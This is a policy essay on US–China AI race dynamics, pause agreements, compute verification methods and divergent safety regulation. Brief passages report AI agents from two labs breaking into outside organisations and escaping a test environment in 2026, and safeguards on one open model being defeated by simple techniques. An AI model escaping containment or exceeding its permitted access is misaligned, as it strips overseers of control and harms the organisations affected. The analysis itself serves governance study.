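In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the teams' enmity. If e is 1, they consider losing as bad as a disaster.

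Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower must cut its own safety below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower prefers to stay behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader can maintain that much safety without losing. If e is 1, a lead of 0.8 allows 80% safety and a lead of 0.1 allows only 10%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety a given lead allows, up to the maximum of 1.

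In this model, disaster is less likely when the leading team is known to be far ahead than when its lead is small. But Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowing more about capabilities increased the danger overall. Suppose there are two teams, e is 1, and capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If everyone knows, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead. That lead averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%.

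Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2024, using a model in which a lead improves a team's odds but doesn't guarantee victory. They found that discovering a wide gap usually reduces the danger more than discovering a close race increases it. Published measurements could therefore calm or alarm the United States and China, depending on which ones officials believe. Raschka's three-month figure suggests a close race, while a ninefold advantage in compute suggests a wide gap.

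Roussel and colleagues' model shows how a capability gap affects a pause. The table applies their formulas for C, the cost of losing control, to unequal states when the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. The first row repeats the result for equal states.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | C at which the follower would join a pause | C at which the leader would pause even if the follower raced |
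|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal states) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 1.0 |

A wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. When C is 2, equal states can pause together if they trust each other. At 80%, the follower races whatever the leader does, and the leader then races too. At 90%, the leader is willing to pause alone, but the follower still races, with a one-in-three chance of overtaking. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of risky technology races by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, also examines how states that are ahead or behind trade safety for speed.

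The chance of catastrophe is 15% when both states race, but only about 5% when the leader pauses at 90%, because the careful state will probably win. A very large gap makes an agreement harder to reach, but also makes the lack of one less dangerous. The moderate gap is the worst of the three because it rules out a joint pause without making the leader feel safe. Nobody yet knows whether the American lead is closer to 80% or 90%. If C were above 3.7, all three pairs of states could pause together.

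### How long a lead protects a country that stops

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how long a leader that stopped would keep its lead. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion (learning from the leader). Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so the follower slows down as it catches up. In the main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. It initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, though Gan derives that share from other assumptions instead of measuring it. If a follower six months behind has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it, it catches up in 4.4 months.

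Gan calculates an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, using the level of danger from an AI Futures Project scenario. The chance falls to 29% if only the leader pauses for a year while continuing its safety research, and to 27% if both pause, so an agreement adds little at first. But after 12 months the follower would overtake a leader that had paused alone, whereas a joint pause could continue and reduce the chance to 7% after two years. These figures assume that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, even a two-year joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, because the follower eventually finishes with less safety research behind it.

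A joint pause also becomes more fragile with time. Both countries keep adding chips, so a follower that cheats later can catch up faster. The catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year of the pause and to 5.7 after two, even though the visible gap between the models hasn't changed. In the example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, a race at 1 and undetected cheating at 3.2, so cheating is deterred only if the chance of discovering it in time is at least 32%. As the available time shrinks, the countries must pay for more intensive monitoring to keep the chance that high. After 18.9 months they would rather race than pay. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it would prevent any agreement from starting.

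Inequality can either prolong or shorten an agreement. A follower with less compute takes longer to catch up, which gives the leader more time to respond and makes the agreement last longer. But a follower that expects to get less from cooperation is more tempted to cheat. If the leader's expected share of control over the future rises from 50% to 60%, the agreement lasts only 2.9 months. The most durable arrangement would therefore combine unequal computing power with a fairly equal division of the results, but a leader may find it hard to promise such a division credibly.

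The example also allows a comparison of Amodei's controls. Once the leader has stopped, the follower takes 2.9 months longer to catch up if the rate of diffusion is halved, and 1.3 months longer if the growth of its research capacity is halved. On those figures, preventing copying gives the leader more time than restricting chips does. If the follower keeps racing, a domestic cap on the leader's monthly risk raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slows the leader most near the end and lets the less careful follower draw level. The problem is the timing of this particular cap, and a domestic limit that slowed the leader more evenly would do better.

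### Countries that have to wait for a warning

For most governments, the gap that matters is between themselves and a few foreign companies. Government evaluators can test a closed model only with its developer's permission, and usually only on the developer's terms. AISI, the British AI Security Institute, found that the most capable models in its cyber tests were always closed. Amodei's plan would give much better access to groups such as METR, an American non-profit, but does not guarantee it to a public institute in Kenya or South Korea. Access can also end suddenly, as it did for foreign users of two Anthropic models after the US directive of June 2026.

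Access to warnings about software flaws is also unequal. When Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, it first gave access to selected cyber defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a head start before attackers got similar models. It lasted about five months, until Zhipu released GLM-5.3. Simple techniques defeated that model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of the simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, but a US government agency also assessed GLM-5.3's cyber abilities and found it the most capable open model.

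Countries outside the chosen group benefited when software companies repaired the flaws and sent out updates. But they did not choose which systems the defenders examined first, and they may have learned of a flaw only when the repair became public, which can be too late. Bogaart and colleagues report an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied published Firefox repairs that had not yet reached users. It built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. A hospital that installs updates slowly is exposed for even longer.

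A smaller gap between open and closed models would help these countries' evaluators, who could examine near-frontier models without asking permission. It would also leave their defenders less time to prepare, because attackers would get the same model on the same day. Guaranteed early warnings would solve more of this problem than widening or narrowing the gap. The leading powers could include such warnings in what they offer other countries in return for accepting common rules.

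### What evidence would settle the question

The November controls should show how much of China's progress depends on American technology. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. If they do, American officials will have some reason to think that the United States could slow down alone for a while. If the lag stays at three or four months, Chinese developers can probably keep up through their own research, and Washington would need an agreement much sooner. Researchers would have to compare unreleased models as well as public ones to measure the lag. Evaluators inside the American laboratories could publish how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones, but China would need a similar arrangement.

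Governments might refuse an agreement for reasons other than the capability gap, so measuring the gap alone cannot show whether it is the obstacle. Negotiators could test this by offering China and the United States two limits with the same inspections: a freeze at present abilities and a ceiling that both countries could reach. If China accepted only the ceiling and the United States accepted only the freeze, the gap would be the main obstacle. If either government rejected both limits, narrowing the gap would not be enough to get it to agree.

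## Can states that distrust each other check compliance?

If the United States and China agreed on a freeze or a ceiling, each would need to know that the other was keeping to it. Letting inspectors look everywhere would allow each government to check without trusting the other, but rivals rarely agree to this.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute the rarity of arms control to a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but if it reveals too much, the monitoring state may gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. A deal is possible only if some level of openness avoids both problems. If inspections revealed nothing a rival could exploit, states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, by making inspections thorough enough.

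States can avoid the trade-off when they can check an agreement from outside. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s needed no inspections because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them under construction. Limits on air forces were harder because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft. Britain also opposed inspections that would have shown how far its stocks of war material had fallen.

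### Missiles and Iraq

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not reliably track these missiles because their launchers moved, often at night, so the treaty needed inspectors. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and industrial processes.

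In the second round, the United States proposed access to only one production facility. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type, without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet Union might still have hidden some violations, but both governments accepted that risk.

Inspections in Iraq failed after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The security office that had concealed the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. According to Coe and Vaynman, thorough inspections would have endangered his life. The United States took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and it invaded in 2003.

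The missile sensor revealed only one narrow fact, while inspectors in Iraq could have learned how to reach Saddam. This comparison supports the theory but does not prove it, because the cases differ in other ways. The two superpowers negotiated as equals, while Iraq had just lost a war to a country that wanted its government gone. Still, the Iraqi case suggests that a government that is keeping an AI agreement may refuse to open a laboratory to protect its secrets.

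*The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists the INF Treaty among several abandoned treaties. It also notes that Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, another nuclear treaty, a year after invading Ukraine in 2022. Good inspections can show that a state is complying, but they cannot make it stay in an agreement. An article in War on the Rocks argues that states can still reach arms control agreements when relations are tense.

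### Why AI is a difficult case

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 military technologies and identifies two features that make them hard to control. One is how hard it is to tell military and civilian uses apart, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many other secrets inspectors might discover.

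Nuclear technology has only the first problem. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but inspecting it reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces, so states have accepted intrusive inspections. Anti-satellite weapons have both problems, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and satellites serve much of the economy and the armed forces. Three rounds of US-Soviet talks on these weapons failed. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of the two problems a "dead zone" for arms control and expect AI to fall into it.

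Coe and Vaynman's argument is strong for limits on military AI, because an inspector would need to see inside a system to know what it was for. It is weaker for a limit on all large training runs, since the purpose of a run would not matter. They give a similar example from the 1930s, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Spies could probably have checked compliance, but the economic cost might have been too high. A general limit on training would also have an economic cost, and inspectors would still have to distinguish training a model from running one, even though many of the same chips can do both.

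How much a state risks by letting inspectors in depends on what they examine:

- **Model weights** are the most sensitive, because a rival that copied them would have the whole model.
- **Training code** contains the methods that keep a developer ahead. An inspector might remember a valuable idea without copying anything.
- **Data centres** are large and hard to hide. Counting their chips reveals a country's computing power, but an inspector can't carry that power home.

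An agreement that limits chips is easier to check than one that limits what models can do. But many data centres also serve banks, intelligence agencies or armed forces, and an inspector who learned how a centre is secured could help someone attack it.

### Ways of checking

Satellites, electricity records and chip registers help governments find chips. Inspectors, training records and devices built into chips help governments learn how the chips are used. Whistleblowers can help with either.

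| Method | What it detects | What a rival learns | How a state could evade it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Large data centres | Location and size | Use smaller or disguised sites | In use |
| Electricity monitoring | Steady, heavy use of power, and signs of training at known sites | How industry uses power, and where the grid is vulnerable | Hide chips behind a larger customer's meter, or generate power on site | Utilities use it against theft; prototypes exist for AI |
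| Chip register | New chips that go missing | Total computing power and its location | Use chips made before the register began | Proposal |
| Inspections | Undeclared chips or activity at a declared site | The site's layout, security and perhaps customers | Move the work elsewhere | Routine for nuclear sites; proposal for AI |
| Training records | False claims about a declared run | Possibly data, code and weights | Leave a run undeclared | Prototype on small models |
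| Devices in chips | Forbidden uses, which they could also block | Little, unless someone has added a backdoor | Tamper with chips or use older ones | Basic features exist; a version rivals could trust does not |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and plans | Whatever the person knows | Keep teams small and frighten staff | Available now |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. The large data centres that Epoch AI catalogued using satellite images, permits and company documents hold only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI did not look for smaller sites, so a full search would find more.

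Electricity records could reveal some of those smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 16 H100s and their cooling would use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. They would also run day and night, while most businesses use much less power when they close. Utilities already look for this kind of pattern. In British Columbia, a power company compared readings from different parts of its network to find cannabis growers stealing electricity, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

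A cheater could instead put the chips inside a factory or large office that already uses a lot of power. Parshall finds that in many scenarios, inspectors would have to visit about as many sites as the US workplace safety agency does, around 30,000 a year. The number of visits needed depends heavily on the size of the secret project. Suppose 200,000 buildings could each hide 16 chips. If a project used 1,250 of them, for a total of 20,000 chips, inspectors visiting buildings at random would need about 480 visits for a 95% chance of finding one of them. If it used ten buildings, they would need about 52,000 visits.

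Power meters can also show what a known data centre is doing. During training, many chips work in step, so their power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) concludes that a meter outside the operator's control can detect this kind of training, and that hiding it is expensive. But other work with a similar cycle can set off false alarms. Sensors next to the chips have distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, though some forms of deception can still defeat them. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests this approach with measurements from an Nvidia H200 chip. These sensors are the closest thing AI has to the missile sensor, because inspectors could use them to answer a narrow question without seeing the weights.

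A chip register would rely on the fact that few companies make advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of them, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Existing chips are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them, but knowing the owner does not always reveal where a chip is. The AI Futures Project expects that inspectors would eventually find 98.5% of today's chips under its own plan, which would leave about 300,000 hidden. That is 15 times as many as Parshall thinks a secret project would need to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in two years.

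Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check them in person. Scher and colleagues would combine visits with cameras, sensors and devices in the chips. If these measures could not rule out forbidden work, the chips would have to be switched off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Confirming that a machine is off reveals very little about the models it has run, which makes this the safest check for the host's secrets. It is also the most expensive, because the chips earn nothing while they are off.

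Training records would let permitted work continue. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a method in which a developer records short "fingerprints" of a model's behavior during training, and a checker occasionally repeats part of the run to see whether the results match. The method worked with little extra effort on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, but frontier models are far larger. Repeating part of a run normally requires the code, the data and a saved copy of the model, so rivals would need a secure place to do it, with computers that both trusted.

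*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world to avoid the need for computers that both sides trust. Inspectors could later compare this record with the operator's account. The record would not show whether the data centre's work broke any rules, and the method would miss data centres that inspectors did not know about.

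Some of the checking could be built into chips. Nvidia's H100 already has a protected area meant to keep code and data hidden even from the chip's owner. In principle, a developer could use it to prove something about a training run without revealing the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the technology needs more research before regulators could rely on it for AI chips.

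Rivals would also have to trust whoever designed the device. China would be unlikely to accept an American component that could read or disable its chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each side design its own security processor and that chips work only when both processors agree. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices. If they tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. That might deter someone who needed thousands of chips for a training run, but a thief might need only one compromised device to steal a model, and random testing would probably miss it.

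Whistleblowers need no new technology, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that methods based on people could be ready soonest. Whistleblowers can also report things that no sensor measures, such as whether a company is following a loosely worded safety commitment, an example given in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). In Iraq, the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law exposed weapons work that the United States had missed for years. But he defected because of a family quarrel, and a treaty can't rely on such events. As AI systems do more of the research, a secret project may also employ fewer people who could report it.

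Secret sites are the biggest weakness in checking compliance. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposed systems and find that the proposals focus more on monitoring known data centres than on finding hidden ones. They expect monitoring known sites to remain possible, though at a higher cost, even if dangerous training comes to need much less compute. They expect searching for hidden sites to become impractical much sooner.

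### How early inspectors have to catch a cheater

An agreement can survive some missed violations as long as cheating does not pay. In Aarne and Petrie's model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, while losing an AI race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If one state cheats and the other finds out, both start racing. Cheating does not pay if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

U(W) is the value of winning the race, and P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to cheat wins.

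In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the cheater has more than a 74% chance of winning, since 1/(1.5 × 0.9) = 0.74. If the two states are equally strong and the other state discovers the violation immediately, each has about a 50% chance of winning. The cheater's chance rises the longer it works in secret.

Aarne and Petrie do not estimate how fast that chance grows. Suppose it starts at 50% and rises by four percentage points each month the cheating goes unnoticed.

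| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Chance of winning at which cheating starts to pay | Time inspectors have to discover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% | 5 months |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% | 6 months |
| 2 | 10% | 56% | 1.4 months |
| 2 | 33% | 75% | 6.2 months |
| 3 | 10% | 37% | None |

In the last row, a state gains by cheating even if the other state notices at once. Better inspections cannot save an agreement if a government values victory that highly and thinks the danger is low. If the danger is high enough, even a state that is certain to win does not gain by cheating. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at 1/U(W), but their formula gives 1 − 1/U(W). When winning is worth 1.5, the threshold is therefore a risk of one third instead of two thirds, which makes agreements more stable than Aarne and Petrie suggest.

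The same formula shows why a leader might refuse to join. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning without an agreement, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it in the main example, slightly more than the agreement's value of 1. To persuade it to join, the follower would have to offer concessions worth at least 0.08.

The model treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Most governments would probably prefer defeat to a catastrophe, which makes racing, and therefore cheating, somewhat more attractive than it appears in the table. The model also assumes that any violation ends the agreement, but governments might argue for months about an ambiguous one. The cheater keeps working during that time, so the time spent arguing matters as much as the time inspectors take.

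Chips that block forbidden training would make it harder to start cheating. But if one state found a way around them, its rival's chips would still block that training, and the cheater could gain a larger lead. Combining the chips with outside checks would be safer than relying on the chips alone.

In Gan's model of a joint pause, states have less time to respond to a secret project as countries add chips. The agreement fails once a state would have less than 6.9 months before such a project reached the level at which both sides had stopped. A follower with as much compute as the leader would require about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The calculation includes the cost of monitoring but not the value of the secrets it exposes, so a real agreement might fail sooner.

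### Would a state with a decisive lead use it?

Inspections can show what a country is building but not how it would use a decisive lead. A rival that expects the worst might attack before the lead becomes permanent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It considers four kinds of signal, each of which requires some sacrifice.

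| Signal | How it works | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | The country makes a public promise, so breaking it would damage its reputation | A country that dominates the world may no longer care |
| Sunk costs | It pays a price now that it cannot recover | An aggressive country would pay too, to avoid being attacked before it is ready |
| Instalment costs | It commits itself to future payments, whatever it does later | An aggressive country would accept these for the same reason |
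| Reducible costs | It pays a price now and recovers some of it by keeping its promise | The price would have to exceed the gain from abusing its lead |

The last of these looks the most promising because it changes what the country gains by keeping its promise. The United States might, for example, place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise. But if those assets were worth 20 and dominating China were worth 100, an aggressive government would still break the promise. Someone would also have to stop the United States from taking the assets back after it became far stronger than every other country.

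Intentions can also change. Beijing might believe the current president and still worry about the next one, or about how power would affect either of them. Regular diplomacy could provide fresh evidence of American intentions, but words alone are weak evidence because a government can easily say things it doesn't mean.

A stronger commitment would make abuse impossible. The United States could try to build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, or that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. Patell and Guest point out several problems. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo much of its safety training. The United States would also have to prove that it was not hiding another powerful system. Even a system that refused to attack anyone might invent technology that people could use as a weapon, or help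 build a successor that did not refuse.

These measures might still reduce the risk of war, because a rival does not have to be completely reassured. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive lead is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would gain it if so, and a 40% chance that the United States would then abuse it. The combined risk is 10%. If American signals reduced the chance of abuse to 20%, the combined risk would fall to 5%, which might be low enough to make an attack seem unwise. The signals would do much less if China were already sure that the United States was about to gain such a lead.

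### A joint test

The United States and China could find out how severe the trade-off is before signing an agreement. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways of checking nuclear limits in the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues say helped the two countries make progress on arms control. A similar experiment for AI could use one ordinary data centre in each country, with no military customers or frontier models.

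Each host would declare what its chips were doing, but in some periods it would secretly train models. Visiting inspectors would have to identify those periods using only equipment both sides had agreed on, such as outside power meters and traffic recorders. If they caught all of 29 independent attempts to hide training, that would be good evidence that they could catch at least 90% of similar attempts. The hosts would also need to include many periods with honest declarations, to show how often the equipment raised false alarms.

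A separate team from the inspecting country would try to learn as much as possible from the same measurements, such as a model's design, the identity of customers or weaknesses in the building's security. The host would compare the team's findings with the truth. The team might hide its best results, so each country should first run the same exercise against itself.

Each government would also hide several small groups of chips on its territory and challenge the other to find them using electricity records and a limited number of visits. This would be the hardest part to arrange, because the records would reveal a lot about the host's industry. The two countries could begin with one province and one state.

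If the inspectors found nearly everything within a few months and the other team learned nothing valuable, neither government could credibly claim that checking was impossible or too dangerous. If the inspectors detected training but missed the hidden chips, the two governments could limit what happens in known data centres but would have little protection against secret ones. If the inspectors succeeded only with equipment that also exposed secrets, any agreement would have to rely on what each country could see from outside.

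## Do different governance models prevent common safety standards?

Inspectors can check compliance with a rule only if the governments that signed it agree on what it means. The United States, the European Union and China all have rules for advanced AI that their officials describe as safety rules. But an American official may call a model safe if it can't help anyone attack a power grid, while a Chinese official may also require that it not discuss banned political subjects.

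### Rules in the United States, the EU and China

| | United States | European Union | China (mid-2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | A voluntary federal scheme, plus laws in California, New York and Illinois | The AI Act and its Code of Practice | Regulations on algorithms and generative AI, plus a national safety standard |
| Who runs them | The National Security Agency (NSA) and other federal agencies; state authorities | The European Commission's AI Office | The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), alongside other agencies |
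| Which models | Federal: models that are good at hacking. California and New York: over 10²⁶ FLOP, from companies with revenue of at least $500 million | Basic duties from 10²³ FLOP, strict ones from 10²⁵ | Services that could sway or mobilise the public |
| Main duties | Federal: none. States: publish a safety plan, assess risks, report incidents | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, keep models secure | File algorithms and security assessments, test before and after release |
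| What "safety" covers | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious crime, loss of control | The same, plus manipulation and threats to fundamental rights | Political and illegal content, discrimination, some misuse such as malware |

According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), President Trump backed away from an order on advanced AI in May 2026 because of concerns about regulation. He signed one on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the NSA to use classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They may decline, because the order authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or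 permitting requirement".

Some American states impose duties on AI developers. California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires them to publish risk assessments, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Center Forward (2026). New York amended its own law in March to match California's more closely, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law. Illinois also requires outside evaluators, which California and New York leave optional.

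The federal government would like to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025, Trump ordered action against the "most onerous and excessive laws", according to *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (Axios, 2025). But by September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws and also let Washington block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The preference for light rules is therefore strong in the White House but much weaker elsewhere in the US, and other governments can't assume it will last.

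The EU relies on legal duties. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. It also takes public complaints and whistleblower reports through online tools, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Its staff is small for the job. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*.

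The AI Office faced its first difficult case in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. It asked about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, about outside evaluation, and about how the companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the Commission also called a special meeting of its expert advisers on loss-of-control incidents (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

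The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that it applies. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research. If the lawyers are right, the strictest of the three systems does not cover some of the most alarming incidents of 2026.

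In China, companies whose services could sway public opinion must file their algorithms and a security assessment with the CAC, the internet regulator. A standard from the cybersecurity committee TC260 sets out tests that companies must run before release. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese evaluations focused more on politically sensitive content than on abilities that matter for national security. One benchmark from a state-linked think tank put hazardous chemicals under "content security", along with gambling and pornography.

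These details date from mid-2024, and Chinese standards change quickly. A 2024 version of the TC260 standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft removed the reference. Political control is still part of how Chinese officials think about AI safety. In September 2026 China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, accused "hostile forces" of using AI to spread political rumours, according to ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Chen also warned that "certain countries" could mass-produce cyber weapons with American models. American officials have the same worry about Chinese models.

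### What 44 American and Chinese documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects on which China and the United States already agreed. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and papers announcing new models. Most dated from 2023 or later. The researchers left out international declarations, which governments write partly for foreign readers, and the laws of individual states and cities.

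Researchers fluent in both languages read each document line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or type of rule each one covered. Two of the researchers then separately judged how far the two countries agreed on each subject, and settled their differences by discussion. They did not calculate how often their judgements matched, so another team might put some subjects in a different category.

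| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting experts and companies |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave); outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
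| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The strongest agreement is on subjects that commit a government to very little, such as making systems reliable, which nobody opposes, and consulting experts, whose advice a government can ignore. The weak overlap on risk assessments and disclosure matters more, because CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American state laws and the EU's rules now share both. The two studies define their categories differently, but together they suggest that California could agree on a common standard more easily with the EU than with China.

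American policy has also changed a lot since the study. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch. Many of those came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which the government has since rescinded. The study found moderate overlap on registration partly because that order required developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The nearest American equivalents are now state laws, which the study excluded.

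Chinese officials have become more open about the danger of losing control of AI. Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern about it in China in 2024, but much less than in the United States. According to ChinaTechNews, a Chinese internet regulator warned in September 2026 of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI, has said that models should not improve themselves continuously without human involvement. These warnings are not rules, but they give the two countries more to discuss than in 2024.

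### When the same word means different things

Even where the study found moderate overlap, the two countries often used the same word for different practices. Biden's order required developers to report a model if its training used enough computation. China's rule depends on a service's possible influence on the public. The developer of a small model behind a popular news app might have to register it in China and nowhere else, while a very powerful model that a company used only in its own laboratory might fall outside the Chinese rule.

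The two countries also differ on the purpose of outside audits. In voluntary commitments to the White House, American companies promised outside testing because they accepted that independent experts might find problems they had missed. Chinese documents treat it more as a substitute for in-house testing at companies that lack the staff to do it. Both countries could therefore endorse "third-party evaluation", and a large Chinese company could still test its own models.

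The biggest difference is in what evaluations measure. American tests for biological weapons measure whether a model makes an attack easier than it would be with an internet search. The Chinese benchmark checked whether the model produced forbidden content. A model that refuses every direct question about poisons would do well on the Chinese test but might still help a skilled chemist who divided the work into innocent-looking steps.

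The American and European rules are closer in purpose, but they too cover different models. In May 2026, public estimates put three models above California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and around fifteen more between that and the EU's strict threshold of 10²⁵. The EU's AI Office can also add smaller models that it considers dangerous.

### Why the Geneva talks led nowhere

At their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the United States and China could not agree on what the talks were for. American officials wanted to focus on technical matters, and the Chinese side wanted a broader discussion. ChinaTechNews gives this disagreement as one reason the talks failed.

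Governance models partly explain why the United States and China approached talks differently. American officials worried about what particular AI models could do, so they wanted to discuss capabilities and tests. For China, AI policy also includes public opinion, industrial growth and access to chips. But a country that thinks it is behind has another reason to avoid technical detail, which could reveal how far behind it is. China has long resisted bilateral negotiations in areas where it considers itself the weaker side. Some of the apparent difference in approach may therefore have come from the capability gap.

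Americans who took part in the talks say that Chinese delegates repeated prepared points and had no authority to negotiate. Seth Center, who led the American team, blames China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy", which he thinks is unsuited to a subject as new as AI. American officials also found it hard to know whom to negotiate with, because several Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China writes the rules on algorithms, the industry ministry issues guidelines, and separate committees draft technical standards.

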